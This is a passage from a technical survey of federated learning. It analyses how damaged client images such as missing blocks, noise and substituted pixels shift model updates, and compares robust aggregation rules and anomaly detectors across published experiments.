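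The shape of the damage therefore matters, even when the number of lost pixels is the same. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image loses 256 of its 1,024 pixels. If each pixel is lost independently, the chance that one given pixel survives while another is lost is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 19%, however close together they are. Suppose instead that the loss is a randomly placed 16 by 16 block that wraps around the edges, so that every pixel is equally likely to be lost. That chance then drops to 1.6% for two side-by-side pixels, because the edge of the block has to fall exactly between them. For two pixels 16 columns apart, it rises to 25%.

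These chances have nearly the same total over all of one pixel's partners for both kinds of damage, but the block separates fewer near pairs and more distant ones. In photographs, the correlation between pixels usually falls with distance, so if the weights have the same sign, the block produces the smaller gradient.

Lin and colleagues seem to contradict this by concluding that cutout and masking random single pixels give equivalent errors at the same loss rate, up to constant factors. But their proof assumes uncorrelated features, which makes every Sᵢⱼ between different pixels zero, so the shape of the hole cannot affect the error.

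### An example with two pixels

The signs are easiest to see in a two-pixel image. In this example, each pixel has a second moment (average square) of 1, the average product of the two pixels is 0.9, and the best weight for each is 0.5. The example illustrates the formulas and is not a measurement of a deep network.

Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.25 gives each weight a gradient of 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. If the client instead loses each pixel independently with probability 0.25, the gradient is −0.75 × 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.084. If it loses both pixels together in a quarter of its images, the gradient is zero.

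Noise lowers the weights and independent loss raises them. A client that trained on its own data until its weights stopped changing would end up with weights of 0.44 under noise, 0.57 under independent loss and 0.50 under joint loss. On clean images, the model's squared error against the correct predictions would be 1.4% of the variance of those predictions after training under noise, and 1.8% after training under independent loss. The model trained under joint loss would make no error.

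The server cannot detect joint loss here because the client sends the same average update as an honest client. That update contains no error for the server to remove, so a defence that fails to flag the client does no harm.

Earlier in training, blank images change the client's update slightly. They add nothing to the gradient, so the client's average gradient is three quarters as long as an honest client's but points in the same direction. If one client in ten has this fault, plain averaging moves the model 2.5% more slowly. The client's update also varies more from sample to sample relative to its length, as if the client held a quarter fewer images.

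All this assumes that the missing pixels take the average value. A black pixel is about −2 on the normalised scale, so its square is about 4. If both pixels are black in a quarter of the images, each weight gets a gradient of 0.25 × 4 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1.0, eight times the gradient from the noise. The effect of a missing block therefore depends on its fill colour, and can range from none for grey to very large for black.

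### Why the theory of dropout gives a different sign

Dropout is also the name of a standard training method that switches off random parts of a network to prevent overfitting, or learning the accidents of the training data. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known account of the method. Many theoretical papers treat dropout as regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple. Wager and colleagues showed that for linear regression, dropping input features is equivalent to ridge regression after putting the features on a common scale. This result does not establish that missing pixels change a client's update in the same way as Gaussian noise.

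However, that result depends on a correction that a broken camera does not make. Wager and colleagues divide every surviving feature by 1 − q, so that its average over many random deletions equals its original value. In the two-pixel example, this correction changes the gradient from −0.084 to +0.167 for independent loss, and from zero to +0.317 for joint loss. Applying the usual theory to a broken camera would therefore give the wrong sign for independent loss and predict a large effect for joint loss where there is none.

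The corrected version also depends on the shape of the damage, but in the opposite way. In *On the Regularization Properties of Structured Dropout*, Pal, Lane and colleagues (2019) studied linear networks in which training drops hidden units in blocks. The penalty for dropping single units squares each unit's contribution to the output and adds the squares. The penalty for dropping a block adds the contributions first and then squares the sum, which gives a larger number if they point the same way. For the two correlated pixels, the block penalty is 1.9 times as large, the same ratio as 0.317 to 0.167.

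If both versions are fully trained, their models differ only in scale, and the weights learned without the correction are 1/(1 − q) times those learned with it. A classifier that uses only the sign of the output makes the same decisions either way. Lin and colleagues illustrate this by doubling every image value, which halves the trained weights and leaves the predicted labels unchanged.

Noise penalises the weight on every pixel, whereas dropout hardly penalises the weights on features that are rarely active, because dropping a pixel that is already zero changes nothing. Wager and colleagues simulated 50 informative features, each active 4% of the time, among 1,000 uninformative ones. On test cases with an informative feature active, dropout reached 73% accuracy and ridge regression 66%. In images of handwritten digits, if black is stored as zero, a missing block on the empty border has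 no effect, but noise there still pulls the border's weights towards zero.

In the statistical literature on missing data, *High-dimensional regression with noisy and missing data* (2011) models missing values as multiplication by random zeros and ones, as the formula for R does. In that setting, though, the analyst knows which values are missing, whereas a client's training software treats a zeroed block as part of the picture.

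### Substituted pixels

Suppose now that the client's missing pixels are filled with other values, which average zero and have nothing to do with the original image or its label. Let Zᵢⱼ be the average product of the replacement values at i and j, and let Dᵢⱼ be the chance that both original pixels are lost. Then

gradient = (R∘S + D∘Z)w − (1 − q)c

The label term is the same as for missing pixels, because a replaced pixel carries as little information about the label as a missing one. The new term, D∘Z, comes from the extra variance. Uninformative values affect the model's output, and training lowers the weights to reduce that effect.

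If the two-pixel client replaces both pixels in a quarter of its images with independent random values of variance 1, the missing-pixel part of the gradient is zero and the substituted values contribute 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.25 gives the same gradient. If the client instead replaces single pixels independently, the two parts have opposite signs and the gradient is −0.084 + 0.125 = +0.041.

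Pixels from another image have a stronger effect because they are correlated with each other. Replacing both pixels with a pair from another image gives 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.45) = 0.238, nearly twice the effect of random values. Because the image has only two pixels, this replaces all of it but keeps its label, so a quarter of the labels are effectively random. After full training, the weights would settle at 0.375, three quarters of their correct value.

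Lin and colleagues analysed a similar corruption, which replaces random single pixels with Gaussian values, again with the 1/(1 − q) correction. Their penalty is the sum of a masking term, which comes from the lost pixels, and a noise term. Testing a defence on Gaussian noise therefore covers only the noise part of pixel substitution.

### What changes in a convolutional network

The first layer of a convolutional network slides small filters, often 3 by 3 pixels, across the image and applies the same weights everywhere, so a filter's gradient is a sum over all positions. If a quarter of the pixels in a CIFAR-10 image are missing independently, about 92% of the 3 by 3 windows lose at least one pixel. A 16 by 16 block also covers a quarter of the image, but if it lies well inside the image, it leaves 68% of the windows intact, so most positions still contribute a clean gradient. It blanks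 19% of the windows completely and cuts through the remaining 12.5%. If the block is black, the windows along its border contain a sharp edge that was not in the scene.

Tompson, Goroshin and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Object Localization Using Convolutional Networks*, studied dropout that removes single values inside a convolutional network. When one of two neighbouring values is removed, the other still supplies nearly the same gradient to the shared filter. They concluded that the main effect is a lower effective learning rate, and in their first experiments ordinary dropout lengthened training without preventing overfitting. *DropBlock* (2018) removes whole blocks of values for the same reason. A block missing from the input image removes more information because, as DeVries and Taylor note, whatever it covered is also absent from every later layer, except for what the context reveals.

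Normalisation layers can completely change how the damage affects the update. During training, a batch normalisation layer subtracts each channel's average over a batch of images and divides by the standard deviation, and the damage changes both of these values. The table applies this operation directly to the two pixels, using the averages of a very large batch. In real networks the layer usually comes after a convolution, so the figures only show how large the effect can be.

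| Damage in the two-pixel example | Gradient per weight | With batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.25 | +0.125 | +0.010 |
| Each pixel lost independently, q = 0.25 | −0.084 | +0.015 |
| Both lost together, set to the average | 0 | +0.127 |
| Both lost together, set to black | +1.000 | +0.393 |
| Both replaced by random values | +0.125 | +0.125 |
| Both replaced from another image | +0.238 | +0.238 |

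Normalisation reverses whether noise or missing blocks are easier to notice in a client's update. Noise makes the pixels more variable, and the normalisation layer scales them back down, so the weights need to shrink much less and the noisy client's gradient almost disappears. Blocks set to the average make the pixels less variable, so the layer enlarges the surviving values by about 15%. The correct weights are then too large, and the client with missing blocks, whose update was unnoticeable without the layer, now sends about the same shift as the noisy client did without it. This shift is mostly a change of scale, however, and may do little harm to a classifier.

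### Several local passes and lasting damage

The gradients so far describe a single small step, but federated clients usually take many steps before they send an update. *On the Outsized Importance of Learning Rates in Local Update Methods* (2020) shows that for squared-error problems like this one, a client that takes several steps is in effect training on a distorted version of its error function. The client's learning rate and number of steps determine the distortion.

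In the two-pixel example, one step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes each weight by −0.0125 under noise and by +0.0084 under independent loss. After 50 steps the changes are −0.058 and +0.067, so independent loss now causes the larger shift. Joint loss to the average value still causes no shift on average, however many steps the client takes.

A client that makes several passes over its data also sees the same damaged images each time. Bishop's analysis assumes fresh noise each time an image comes up, whereas a corrupted file has the same hole on every pass. Lin and colleagues found that even simple linear models behave quite differently when the alterations are computed once in advance. A large network might also memorise the particular pattern of noise in each file. According to *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (Wei, Kakade and Ma, 2020), dropout affects deep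 networks partly through the randomness it adds to each training step, much as small batches do. Fixed damage doesn't add new randomness on each pass. According to *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024), researchers have developed little theory for dropout combined with stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method that clients use.

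A dead patch on a sensor is still more regular, because it hides the same pixels in every image. If the two-pixel client always loses the second pixel, the gradient on the first is −0.45. This is more than five times as large as under independent loss, although the client also loses twice as many pixels. The first pixel's weight would eventually rise from 0.5 to 0.95 to compensate for the missing second pixel.

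### When the block hides what decides the class

In the example so far, both pixels matter equally. Suppose instead that only the first determines the label, so the correct weights are 1 and 0, and the second is merely correlated with it, as water is with ships. With independent loss at q = 0.25, the first pixel's gradient is zero and the second's is −0.75 × 0.25 × 0.9 = −0.169, so the client's update raises the second pixel's weight above zero. Training to the end would give weights of 0.72 and 0.41. This changes the pixels' relative weights, which, unlike a change of scale, can alter the labels the model predicts.

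Lin and colleagues prove a related result for linear regression with random masks. If the mask hides the informative features less often than the others, the error from systematically wrong predictions shrinks. If it hides them more often, the upper limit on that error rises to the level of a model that always predicts zero, though the actual error may be lower. Results with deep networks are less alarming. DeVries and Taylor first designed cutout to cover the parts of each image that activated the network most strongly, often heads, legs or wheels. This worked well, but covering random blocks worked just as well. Blanking regions can even be useful augmentation, the deliberate alteration of training images to improve a model. However, those networks saw a new hole in each image on every pass, so they could learn from the hidden part on another pass.

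If a client's damage is permanent, its training images may never show the hidden part. If the rest of the image gives no clue to the class either, a classifier can still reduce its error by favouring the most common class on that client. When classes are evenly distributed, the changes that favour each class roughly cancel out. But if the client holds mostly pictures of cars, each blank image labelled "car" trains the model to predict "car" for blank images. Even a block that removes all the related pixels together is then no longer harmless.

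## How much harm do corrupted images do, and do robust aggregation rules reduce it?

Damaged images can leave a client's update unchanged or shift it a long way, so only experiments can show how much they harm a real model. In 2019, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* suggested that plain averaging might be inherently robust to small amounts of noise, but left the question open. Later experiments mostly support this for small photographs. On CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise in the images of 30% to 50% of clients lowered the accuracy of plain averaging by between zero and seven percentage points. On medical images, accuracy fell by as much as fifteen points. Robust aggregation rules recovered part of the lost accuracy in some experiments but did worse than plain averaging in others.

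A corrupted client may or may not harm the model, and a defence may or may not detect it, so there are four possible outcomes. Excluding a harmful client improves the model, while missing one leaves the model damaged. Keeping a harmless client does no damage, but excluding one loses its data, which can make a defended model worse than an undefended one.

### Noisy images and wrong labels

Eslami Abyane and colleagues combined four attacks, four simulated faults and four aggregation rules (plain averaging, Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean) into 496 configurations. They ran each configuration ten times and reported the median accuracy. They corrupted 10%, 30% or 50% of the clients and varied how unevenly the classes were spread.

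One of the faults was Gaussian image noise, scaled to each image's own pixel variance. The level was chosen by eye to imitate a fault, because stronger noise made the pictures unrecognisable. The table shows how many points of accuracy plain averaging lost when half the clients were corrupted, as a mean over the three levels of unevenness. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

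| Corruption on half the clients | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian image noise | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| Three quarters of the images deleted | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| "Overlap": images copied under another label | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Three quarters of the rarer classes deleted | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Random labels | 39.0 | 21.3 |
| Random Gaussian updates | 66.1 | 77.8 |
| Reversed and enlarged updates | 66.1 | 77.8 |

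The last two rows are equal because both attacks reduced the model to chance accuracy. On CIFAR-10, this happened with only 10% of the clients corrupted.

On CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise therefore did more than eleven times as much damage when clients sent it as updates as when the same share of clients had it in their images. A defence that stops corrupted updates prevents a collapse, but it may have little room to improve results when the images are corrupted instead.

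On CIFAR-10, deleting 37.5% of all the training images lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, not much less than the noise did. This suggests that the noise did harm mostly by making images useless for training, whereas the random labels led the model to learn false associations. Excluding the noisy clients with a perfect detector would have removed half of the training images. Judging by the deletion result, that would probably have lowered accuracy about as much as the noise did.

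The overlap fault mixes up the two most common classes and leaves the pictures intact, so it tests wrong labels, not damaged pixels.

### What the robust rules did

Eslami Abyane and colleagues left the faults out when they compared the robust rules on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, because the faults did so little harm on those datasets. That comparison covers only attacks, and the best rule depended on the attack.

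When corrupted clients sent random Gaussian updates on CIFAR-10, Krum usually performed as well as it did without an attack, even with half the clients corrupted. The median coped with 10% of clients corrupted but failed at higher shares, and the trimmed mean failed even at 10%. Random client selection is a likely reason for these failures. The server picked ten of the 100 clients in each round and set the trim by the expected number of attackers, which is one when 10% are corrupted. By a short calculation, two or more attackers are picked in about 26% of those rounds. When 30% of clients are corrupted, about one round in seven includes five or more attackers, which is enough to defeat the median. Some rounds would also include an unusually high share of clients with faulty cameras, but those rounds would do much less damage.

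With random labels, the order reversed. On moderately uneven CIFAR-10 data with 30% of clients corrupted, plain averaging reached 66.8% accuracy, the trimmed mean 59.0%, the median 54.1% and Krum 41.0%. Eslami Abyane and colleagues suggest that the robust rules could not separate updates that differed because of the attack from those that differed because of a client's unusual mix of classes.

They also ran all four rules in every round and kept whichever result scored best on validation images. When half the clients had random labels, this ensemble reached 60.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 36.4% for plain averaging, the best single rule. The validation images let the server measure harm directly instead of inferring it from distances. But when half the clients sent reversed updates, the ensemble reached only 10%, while Krum alone reached 59%.

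One experiment tested the robust rules on corrupted images, using 1,723 brain scans from six medical centres, about a third of them from patients with Alzheimer's disease. The network was pretrained on ordinary photographs, and the centres trained only its final layers. Without corruption, all the rules reached about 75% accuracy except Krum, whose best and worst runs were 15 points apart. Noise lowered accuracy only slightly, so there was little lost accuracy for the robust rules to recover.

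The overlap fault was far more harmful on the scans, because they have only two classes and the fault confuses them. Accuracy with plain averaging fell to 46%, well below the roughly 65% that a model would get by calling every scan healthy. When few centres were affected, the median and the trimmed mean performed as if there were no fault. When more were affected, they lost less accuracy than plain averaging. This is the study's clearest case of a robust rule offsetting the harm from a data fault, though the fault was in the labels.

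### When noise costs nothing

Two further studies tested Gaussian image noise and got quite different results. Li, Ngai and colleagues (2022), in *Auto-weighted Robust Federated Learning with Corrupted Data Sources*, added very strong noise, at least 2.8 times the typical spread of CIFAR-10 pixels, then brought the values back into the range from 0 to 1. *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* tested the defence FedCRF on CIFAR-10, handwritten characters (FEMNIST) and photographs of skin lesions, using noise with a standard deviation of 1 on the normalised scale. Both studies measured accuracy on clean test images.

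| Images | Source | Noisy clients | Plain averaging, no noise | Plain averaging, noise | Best defence, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Li and colleagues | 50% | 73.6% | 73.6% | 73.7% (geometric median) |
| FEMNIST | Li and colleagues | 50% | 82.1% | 78.3% | 79.8% (Multi-Krum) |
| CIFAR-10 | *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* | 30% | 84.5% | 77.5% | 82.7% (FedCRF) |
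| FEMNIST | *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* | 30% | 74.0% | 72.4% | 72.9% (FedCRF) |
| Skin lesions | *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* | 30% | 68.3% | 53.3% | 62.0% (FedCRF) |

Surprisingly, the stronger noise did no harm on CIFAR-10, while the weaker noise lowered accuracy by seven points. In the first study, every client had an even mix of classes, so the model could still learn every class from the clean half of the clients. In the FedCRF test, the classes were unevenly spread, and a noisy client might have held many of the examples of one class. But Eslami Abyane and colleagues measured a loss that hardly changed with how unevenly the classes were spread, so the uneven spread is probably not the whole explanation. The networks and the length of training also differed.

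On the skin photographs, the model may have learned little beyond which diagnosis is most common. Another method in the test scored 49.1% both with and without noise, as a model that always gave the same answer would. Plain averaging with noisy clients scored only four points higher.

FedCRF recovered a good part of the loss. One version scores each client by the direction, distance and length of its update relative to the coordinate-wise median, then adjusts the scores of similar clients together and weights their updates accordingly. It raised the CIFAR-10 result from 77.5% to 80.8% and produced the 62.0% on skin lesions. Another version checks whether each client's model improves predictions on a clean set of ten images per class held by the server. It did better on CIFAR-10 (82.7%) but reached only 54.4% on skin lesions. Down-weighting noisy clients can therefore help, even though it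 wastes data. The noise test did not include Krum, the median or the trimmed mean, so it gives no direct evidence about them.

The auto-weighting study tested two robust rules, the geometric median and Multi-Krum. On FEMNIST, noise in half the clients caused a loss of 3.9 points, of which the geometric median recovered 0.9 and Multi-Krum 1.5. Without noise, Multi-Krum scored 2.7 points lower than plain averaging, so it would lose more on clean data than it recovers on noisy data. Multi-Krum also scored higher with noise than without on both image datasets, by six points on CIFAR-10. Nothing in the rule explains such a large gain, so its clean baseline may be unusually low.

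The accuracy lost to corrupted images depends at least as much on the task as on the aggregation rule. In the FedNS study described earlier, which also tested black patches, Li and colleagues distorted every image on 15 of 20 clients with a mixture of corruptions and trained with plain averaging. With evenly distributed data, accuracy fell by 4 points on Fashion-MNIST, 12 on CIFAR-10, 27 on satellite images and 33 on tissue slides. This is probably because classifying satellite images and tissue slides depends more on fine texture and colour, which blur and contrast changes destroy, whereas clothing can still be recognised by its outline.

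### Mixed corruptions on kidney-stone images

*FedAgain* (Reyes-Amezcua, Lopez-Tiro and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of damage. It trains a classifier to recognise types of kidney stone in images from three collections, two taken with ordinary cameras and one with an endoscope. Most of the experiments used ten clients and ten rounds, and some used up to 20 clients. The corruptions came from the benchmark by Hendrycks and colleagues, at severities from 1 to 5, and affected up to half of a client's training images.

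The list of corruptions does not include missing blocks, but it does include two related types, impulse noise and spatter. Impulse noise substitutes black or white for scattered pixels, and spatter covers parts of the picture with stains. Each damaged image received one corruption chosen at random, and the study reports results only for all corruptions together, so the separate effects of impulse noise and spatter are unknown.

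The FedAgain method weights each client by

1 / (E × D + ε)

where E is the loss (the average error) of the current shared model on the client's own validation images, D is the distance between the client's new model and the shared one, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A client with a loss of 0.25 and a distance of 0.8 gets about 1.5 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.5 and a distance of 0.6. A client with many damaged images should have a higher loss, but so should an honest client with difficult cases.

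The next table gives the average accuracy over seven sets of kidney-stone images.

| Corrupted clients and severity | Plain averaging | Median | Bulyan | FedAgain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, severity 3 | 75.3% | 74.0% | 76.0% | about 75% |
| 30%, severity 4 | 69.6% | 74.7% | 73.6% | 72.7% |
| 40%, severity 5 | 68.1% | 75.1% | 64.6% | 72.9% |

Under the heaviest corruption, the coordinate-wise median beat plain averaging by seven points, and Bulyan fell behind it. Among ten clients, Bulyan's guarantee covers only one bad client, and this test had four. Reyes-Amezcua and colleagues prefer FedAgain to the median partly because they believe the median requires the number of bad clients as an input. Krum and the trimmed mean do require it, but the coordinate-wise median does not.

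Two inconsistencies weaken this evidence. In the description of the set-up, clients train on damaged images, but in the account of these results, the corrupted clients generate corrupted gradient updates. If the second description is right, the table measures resistance to model poisoning, not to damaged images. The same figures, 75.31% for plain averaging and 73.98% for the median, also appear both for 10% of clients corrupted with evenly spread classes and for 30% with skewed classes, so at least one pair is probably mislabelled. Small differences mean little in any case, since the median's accuracy rose by one point as the corruption became worse.

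The benefit of the median also depended on how the data were divided among clients. With 30% of clients corrupted at severity 3, the median beat plain averaging by 2.9 points when all clients had a similar mix of classes, and by 4.4 points when clients differed in both their classes and their number of images. When each client specialised in a few classes, the median was 1.3 points behind plain averaging, though this comparison includes the doubtful pair of figures.

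### When every client has damaged images

In most of these tests, at least half the clients are clean. *Robust Asymmetric Heterogeneous Federated Learning with Corrupted Clients* damages the same share of images on every client, so there are no clean clients to offset the corrupted ones. Its four clients use different networks, so the server cannot average their parameters. Instead, each client learns to imitate the others' predictions on a shared set of unlabelled images.

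Clients that trained alone on clean CIFAR-10 images averaged 78.0% accuracy on clean test images. This fell to 62.9% when 15 types of corruption affected half of each client's images and to 61.4% when they affected all the images, so most of the harm came from corrupting the first half. Ordinary sharing raised accuracy slightly, to 78.6%, when the training images were clean, but lowered it from 62.9% to 60.1% when half were corrupted, because the clients passed their errors on to one another.

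The study's remedy is to let a client learn only from clients that score at least as well on a set of labelled test images. With half the images damaged, this change alone raised the average from 60.1% to 79.1%, only two points below the same method's result with clean training images. However, the best of the four models also rose from 69% to 80%, although it had no better model to learn from at the start. Some of the gain may therefore come from something else, such as extra local training.

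The study did not test Krum or the median. Neither could have worked in its usual form, because both combine the parameters of identical networks and the study's networks differed. Even with identical networks, there would have been no majority of clean updates to rely on. A fleet of cameras sharing one manufacturing defect would present the same problem, because all the updates would shift together and none would be an outlier.

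### Detection and harm come apart

Most of these studies report only accuracy, which shows whether a defence helped but not whether it correctly identified the clients with corrupted images. The auto-weighting study also tracked the weight given to each client.

In that method, each client reports the loss of the current model on its own training images. The server then gives client i a weight proportional to

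nᵢ × max(0, 1 + N(L̄ − Lᵢ) / λ)

Here nᵢ is the client's number of images and Lᵢ is its loss. L̄ is the average loss of the clients that keep a positive weight, N is their total number of images, and λ is a setting that controls how strict the server is. The server gives a client zero weight when its loss exceeds L̄ by λ/N or more.

In the corruption tests, λ equalled the total number of training images. If 70 of 100 clients with equal numbers of images remain, the cut-off is 1.43 above the average loss. A model that assigns equal probability to ten classes has a loss of 2.30, and confident predictions on random labels produce a higher loss. Clients with random labels are therefore likely to drop out, unless the average loss is also high. A client with missing blocks whose loss is 0.3 above the average would keep 79% of its normal weight.

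The experiments agree with this calculation where they overlap. In a run with ten clients, the weights of the three with shuffled labels had fallen to zero after 350 rounds. In the main CIFAR-10 test, with shuffled labels on half the clients, the method reached 69.7% accuracy, compared with 47.0% for plain averaging, 40.3% for the geometric median and 52.3% for Multi-Krum. But the method relies on clients to report their losses honestly, which a client with a faulty camera can still do but an attacker may not. The operator also has to choose λ, and the study used a value 10,000 times larger for clean data than for corrupted data.

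In the same study, one defence reduced accuracy under noise that did not harm plain averaging. Clustered federated learning, which splits clients into two groups by the direction of their updates, reached 71.7% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 data. With noise on 30% of clients, it fell to 55.0%, while plain averaging stayed at 73.8%. The noise evidently affected the grouping, and the method either excluded useful clients or kept the wrong group.

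The next table sorts the main results by outcome. "Harm" means that plain averaging, or ordinary sharing in the last row, lost accuracy.

| Corruption | Source | Harm? | Did a defence identify the clients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, CIFAR-10 | Eslami Abyane and colleagues | Some | No defence tested |
| Overlap, brain scans | Eslami Abyane and colleagues | Large | Probably, since median and trimmed mean helped |
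| Shuffled labels, CIFAR-10 | Li and colleagues | Large | Yes, weights fell to zero |
| Noise, CIFAR-10 | Li and colleagues | None | Clustering reacted and lost accuracy |
| Noise, CIFAR-10 and skin lesions | *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* | Moderate to large | Yes, FedCRF reduced their weights |
| Mixed corruption, kidney stones | Reyes-Amezcua and colleagues | Moderate | Unknown, accuracy only |
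| Mixed corruption on every client | *Robust Asymmetric Heterogeneous Federated Learning with Corrupted Clients* | Large | No clean clients to separate |

Image corruption that is both harmful and undetected is harder to find in this list, because few studies tested a robust rule on damaged images with correct labels. In the nearest case, Pillutla and colleagues used photographic negatives and found that the geometric median did no better than plain averaging for a convolutional network.

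### Missing blocks as a training aid

Outside federated learning, erasing parts of training images has repeatedly improved classifiers. When DeVries and Taylor trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with cutout, its error on intact test images fell from 4.7% to 4.0%. *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* reports a drop from 3.8% to 3.1% for a larger network. These gains are small, but Gaussian noise lowered accuracy in two of the three federated tests on CIFAR-10.

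The fill colour mattered less than it does in the linear model. In another comparison on CIFAR-10, the Random Erasing study measured an error of 5.2% without erasing, 4.3% with random values, 4.4% with the average colour, 4.6% with black and 4.9% with white. Every fill reduced the error, though black and white reduced it less. The shape of the damage mattered more than the fill colour. In the same study, replacing scattered single pixels with random values did not improve the classifier, and its error rose quickly as more pixels were replaced. This fits the earlier calculation that scattered damage disrupts small convolutional filters in far more places than a block does.

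Erasing stops helping when the block is too large. DeVries and Taylor found that accuracy rose with the size of the square up to a point, then fell, eventually below that of a network trained without cutout. The best square was 16 by 16 pixels for CIFAR-10 but only 8 by 8 for CIFAR-100, perhaps because telling 100 classes apart requires finer detail. The network also needs some images that are mostly visible, so it was important to let the square extend past the edge of the image. Keeping the square inside the image worked about as well if only half the images received one.

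A federation with a few faulty cameras meets that last condition overall, since the honest clients hold intact images. But a client whose images all have holes trains only on those, often for several passes, before the server averages its update with the others, so intact and damaged images never appear in the same training batch. The holes are also permanent, unlike those in cutout. None of the erasing experiments tested this arrangement.

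Cutout also exposes a weakness in defences that rely on the client's loss, such as auto-weighting and FedAgain. A picture with a block missing is harder to classify, so it raises the loss, but training on it may still improve the model. In that case, these defences would reduce the weight of a client whose images were improving the model.

The deletion fault gives a rough idea of how much missing blocks could lower accuracy if they only remove information. If half the clients lost a quarter of every image, the federation would lose 12.5% of its pixels. Eslami Abyane and colleagues deleted three times that share of the training data on CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell by 4.3 points. Such blocks therefore seem unlikely to lower accuracy by more than a few points on similar images. The loss could be larger if the blocks happened to predict the label, or if they hid the small part of a medical image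 that decides the diagnosis.

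## Can detectors that catch noisy clients also find missing blocks?

A detector finds a client with missing blocks only if the damage changes what the detector measures. Gaussian noise in an update changes almost everything a server might measure, but missing blocks can leave some of these quantities almost unchanged. Published tests provide little evidence of how often this happens. Of the six methods described here, only FedNIA's main tests included damaged images with correct labels, and Hallaji and colleagues do not state whether that damage was Gaussian.

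Unlike the median, a detector singles out individual clients, so its mistakes fall on particular hospitals or phones.

### Errors in reconstructing an update

*Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and rebuilds the input from that code. An autoencoder trained on normal inputs rebuilds unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that something is wrong. The method works as follows:

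1. Before the federation starts, the server trains the same kind of model on public data and records the weights after every step.
2. It trains the autoencoder on a random sample of the recorded weights.
3. In each round, it passes the same sample from each client through the autoencoder and measures the reconstruction error.
4. It excludes every client whose error is above the round's average, then averages the rest.

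A detector would notice a client with missing blocks only if the client's weights changed in a way that they don't in normal training, which may not happen. In the two-pixel example, ordinary training from zero raises both weights together. With noise they stop slightly early, and with independently missing pixels they go slightly too far, so both clients' weights stay on or near the path that the autoencoder has learned to reconstruct.

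The cut-off in the last step also depends on the attack. Suppose 90 honest clients have errors spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.2, and ten clients that send Gaussian noise have errors of 10. The cut-off is the average error, 1.9, which separates the two groups. If the ten bad clients instead have missing blocks and errors of 1.3, the average falls to 1.03, and the server excludes all ten along with about 38 honest clients. If a round has 80 honest clients, ten noisy ones and ten with missing blocks, the noisy clients raise the average to 1.93 and the server accepts the clients with missing blocks.

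According to the study, attackers face a dilemma because a small change to an update does little damage and a large one is easy to detect. Its analysis of a linear model shows that the expected damage depends on the average of what the attackers add. Independent noise averages to zero, but the shift caused by a faulty camera may not, so the dilemma may be weaker for image damage than for noise.

### Activations on random images

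FedNIA, the method of Hallaji and colleagues, compares how the clients' models respond to the same inputs. It uses activations, the outputs of the units inside a network:

1. The server generates 100 images of pure Gaussian noise.
2. It runs them through the shared model and each client's model, and averages every unit's activation over the 100 images.
3. It trains an autoencoder on the shared model's averages.
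4. It excludes clients whose reconstruction error is more than two standard deviations above the mean error, then averages the rest.

Probing with noise limits what the server can observe. Take a unit in the first layer that outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative, as the units in FedNIA's tests do. If the unit has weights w and no constant term, its average activation over many noise images with standard deviation 1 is

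‖w‖ / √(2π) ≈ 0.4 ‖w‖

This depends on the length of w but not on its direction. The unit could rely on quite different pixels while its average stayed the same, although later layers, which combine several units, might reveal the difference. In the two-pixel example, fully trained clients would show a 12% fall under noise, a 13% rise under independent loss and no change under joint loss.

The threshold creates a separate problem when many cameras fail. Hallaji and colleagues justify it with Cantelli's inequality, which implies that at most a fifth of any set of scores can be two or more standard deviations above their mean. The method therefore cannot exclude all malicious clients in one round when they make up exactly a fifth of the clients, the highest share in their tests.

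Corrupted clients are easier to detect when they make up a smaller share of the total, but even then the score gap needed to detect them grows with their number. The table shows how far their average score must lie above the honest average for the server to exclude about half of them, if both groups' scores have the same spread.

| Corrupted clients | Required gap, in standard deviations of honest scores |
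|---|---|
| 2% | 2.1 |
| 10% | 3.0 |
| 15% | 4.3 |
| 20% | No gap is large enough |

### A Gaussian profile of honest clients

GShield, the method of Sameera and colleagues, builds its Gaussian profile of honest clients from their scores in the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds. The scores are cosine similarities between the last layers of the clients' gradients, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. In later rounds, the server excludes clients whose scores are too far above or below the profile's mean.

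Checking the last layer's gradient works well for finding wrong labels but probably poorly for finding missing blocks. This gradient is the error in each class's predicted probability multiplied by the features from the previous layer. Suppose a two-class model gives a cat picture a 70% chance of being a cat. With the correct label, the errors for cat and dog are −0.3 and +0.3. Changing the label to "dog" makes them +0.7 and −0.7, which reverses the gradient's direction. If the label is correct but a missing block lowers the cat prediction to 50%, the errors grow to −0.5 and +0.5 but keep their signs. The gradient becomes longer, which doesn't affect cosine similarity, and its direction changes only to the extent that the block alters the features.

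GShield's profile fails when honest clients' scores do not follow a single bell curve, whereas a threshold tuned on Gaussian attackers fails when real damage is less conspicuous than the noise. Suppose 70% of honest clients have similarity scores around 0.80, and the other 30%, which specialise in a few classes, have scores around 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each group. If the server fits the larger group and uses a cut-off of two standard deviations, it accepts scores from 0.70 to 0.90. It then excludes nearly all the specialists but accepts a client whose missing blocks lowered its score from 0.80 to 0.75.

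### Loss on images the server holds

The remaining methods use the loss. Kritharakis and colleagues give the server a set of trusted images:

1. The server calculates the average loss of each client's model on these images.
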